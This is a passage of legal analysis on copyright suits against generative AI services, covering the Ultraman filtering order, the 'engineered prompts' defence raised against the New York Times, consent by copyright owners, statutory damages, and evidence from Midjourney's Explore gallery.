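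By the time of the judgment, the operator had added a keyword filter that worked to some extent, but other words connected with Ultraman still produced images of him. The court ordered the operator to extend the filtering until users entering ordinary prompts related to Ultraman could no longer generate pictures substantially similar to him. The operator must therefore control the output, not just block a list of words. But the order covers prompts "related to Ultraman", and it is unclear whether a request for a giant silver hero would count.

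### The defense that plaintiffs engineered their prompts

OpenAI used a version of this defense in February 2024 when it responded to a suit by the *New York Times*. The company accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" ChatGPT and said that producing the copied articles had taken tens of thousands of attempts. The newspaper's prompts included the openings of its own articles, so its examples are much closer to extraction than to unrequested reproduction.

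Part of the defense is that a copyright owner who requests a copy has consented to it. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), holding that a portrait studio had not authorized copying when its investigator asked a photo lab to copy the studio's pictures. An owner's test prompts can therefore produce usable evidence, at least where the defendant itself made the copies, as the lab did.

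The other argument is that ordinary users would never see such an output. This matters for a secondary claim, which requires infringement by actual users, and could matter for the terms of an injunction. It matters less for direct infringement, where one copy can be enough. US statutory damages are also set per work rather than per copy, up to $150,000 for willful infringement, so Midjourney could owe an award for Spider-Man even if it had generated only one image of him. The number of copies would mainly affect the size of the award within the permitted range.

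A company also can't easily combine this defense with the claim that users are responsible. The case for blaming the user is stronger when the prompt specifies more of the character. A prompt as generic as "Superhero fight scene" looks like something anyone might type, so it is hard to call it engineered.

The courts in Munich and Guangzhou had little reason to worry that the prompts were engineered to produce copies, because asking for a song by its title or a character by name is an obvious way to use a generator. Since those prompts named what they wanted, the evidence didn't concern unrequested copies. The short generic prompts in the Midjourney case also look ordinary, but a handful of images from an unknown number of attempts can't show how often ordinary users receive a protected character.

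The Explore gallery is better evidence of actual use, since subscribers requested those images for their own purposes. But the studios found the images by searching for names such as "Iron Man", so many of the subscribers probably asked for the character. Because the gallery shows prompts, one could count how many of its Spider-Man pictures came from prompts that neither name nor describe him. A random sample of Midjourney's request records would be better still, because a curated gallery may contain a higher share of famous characters than the service normally produces.
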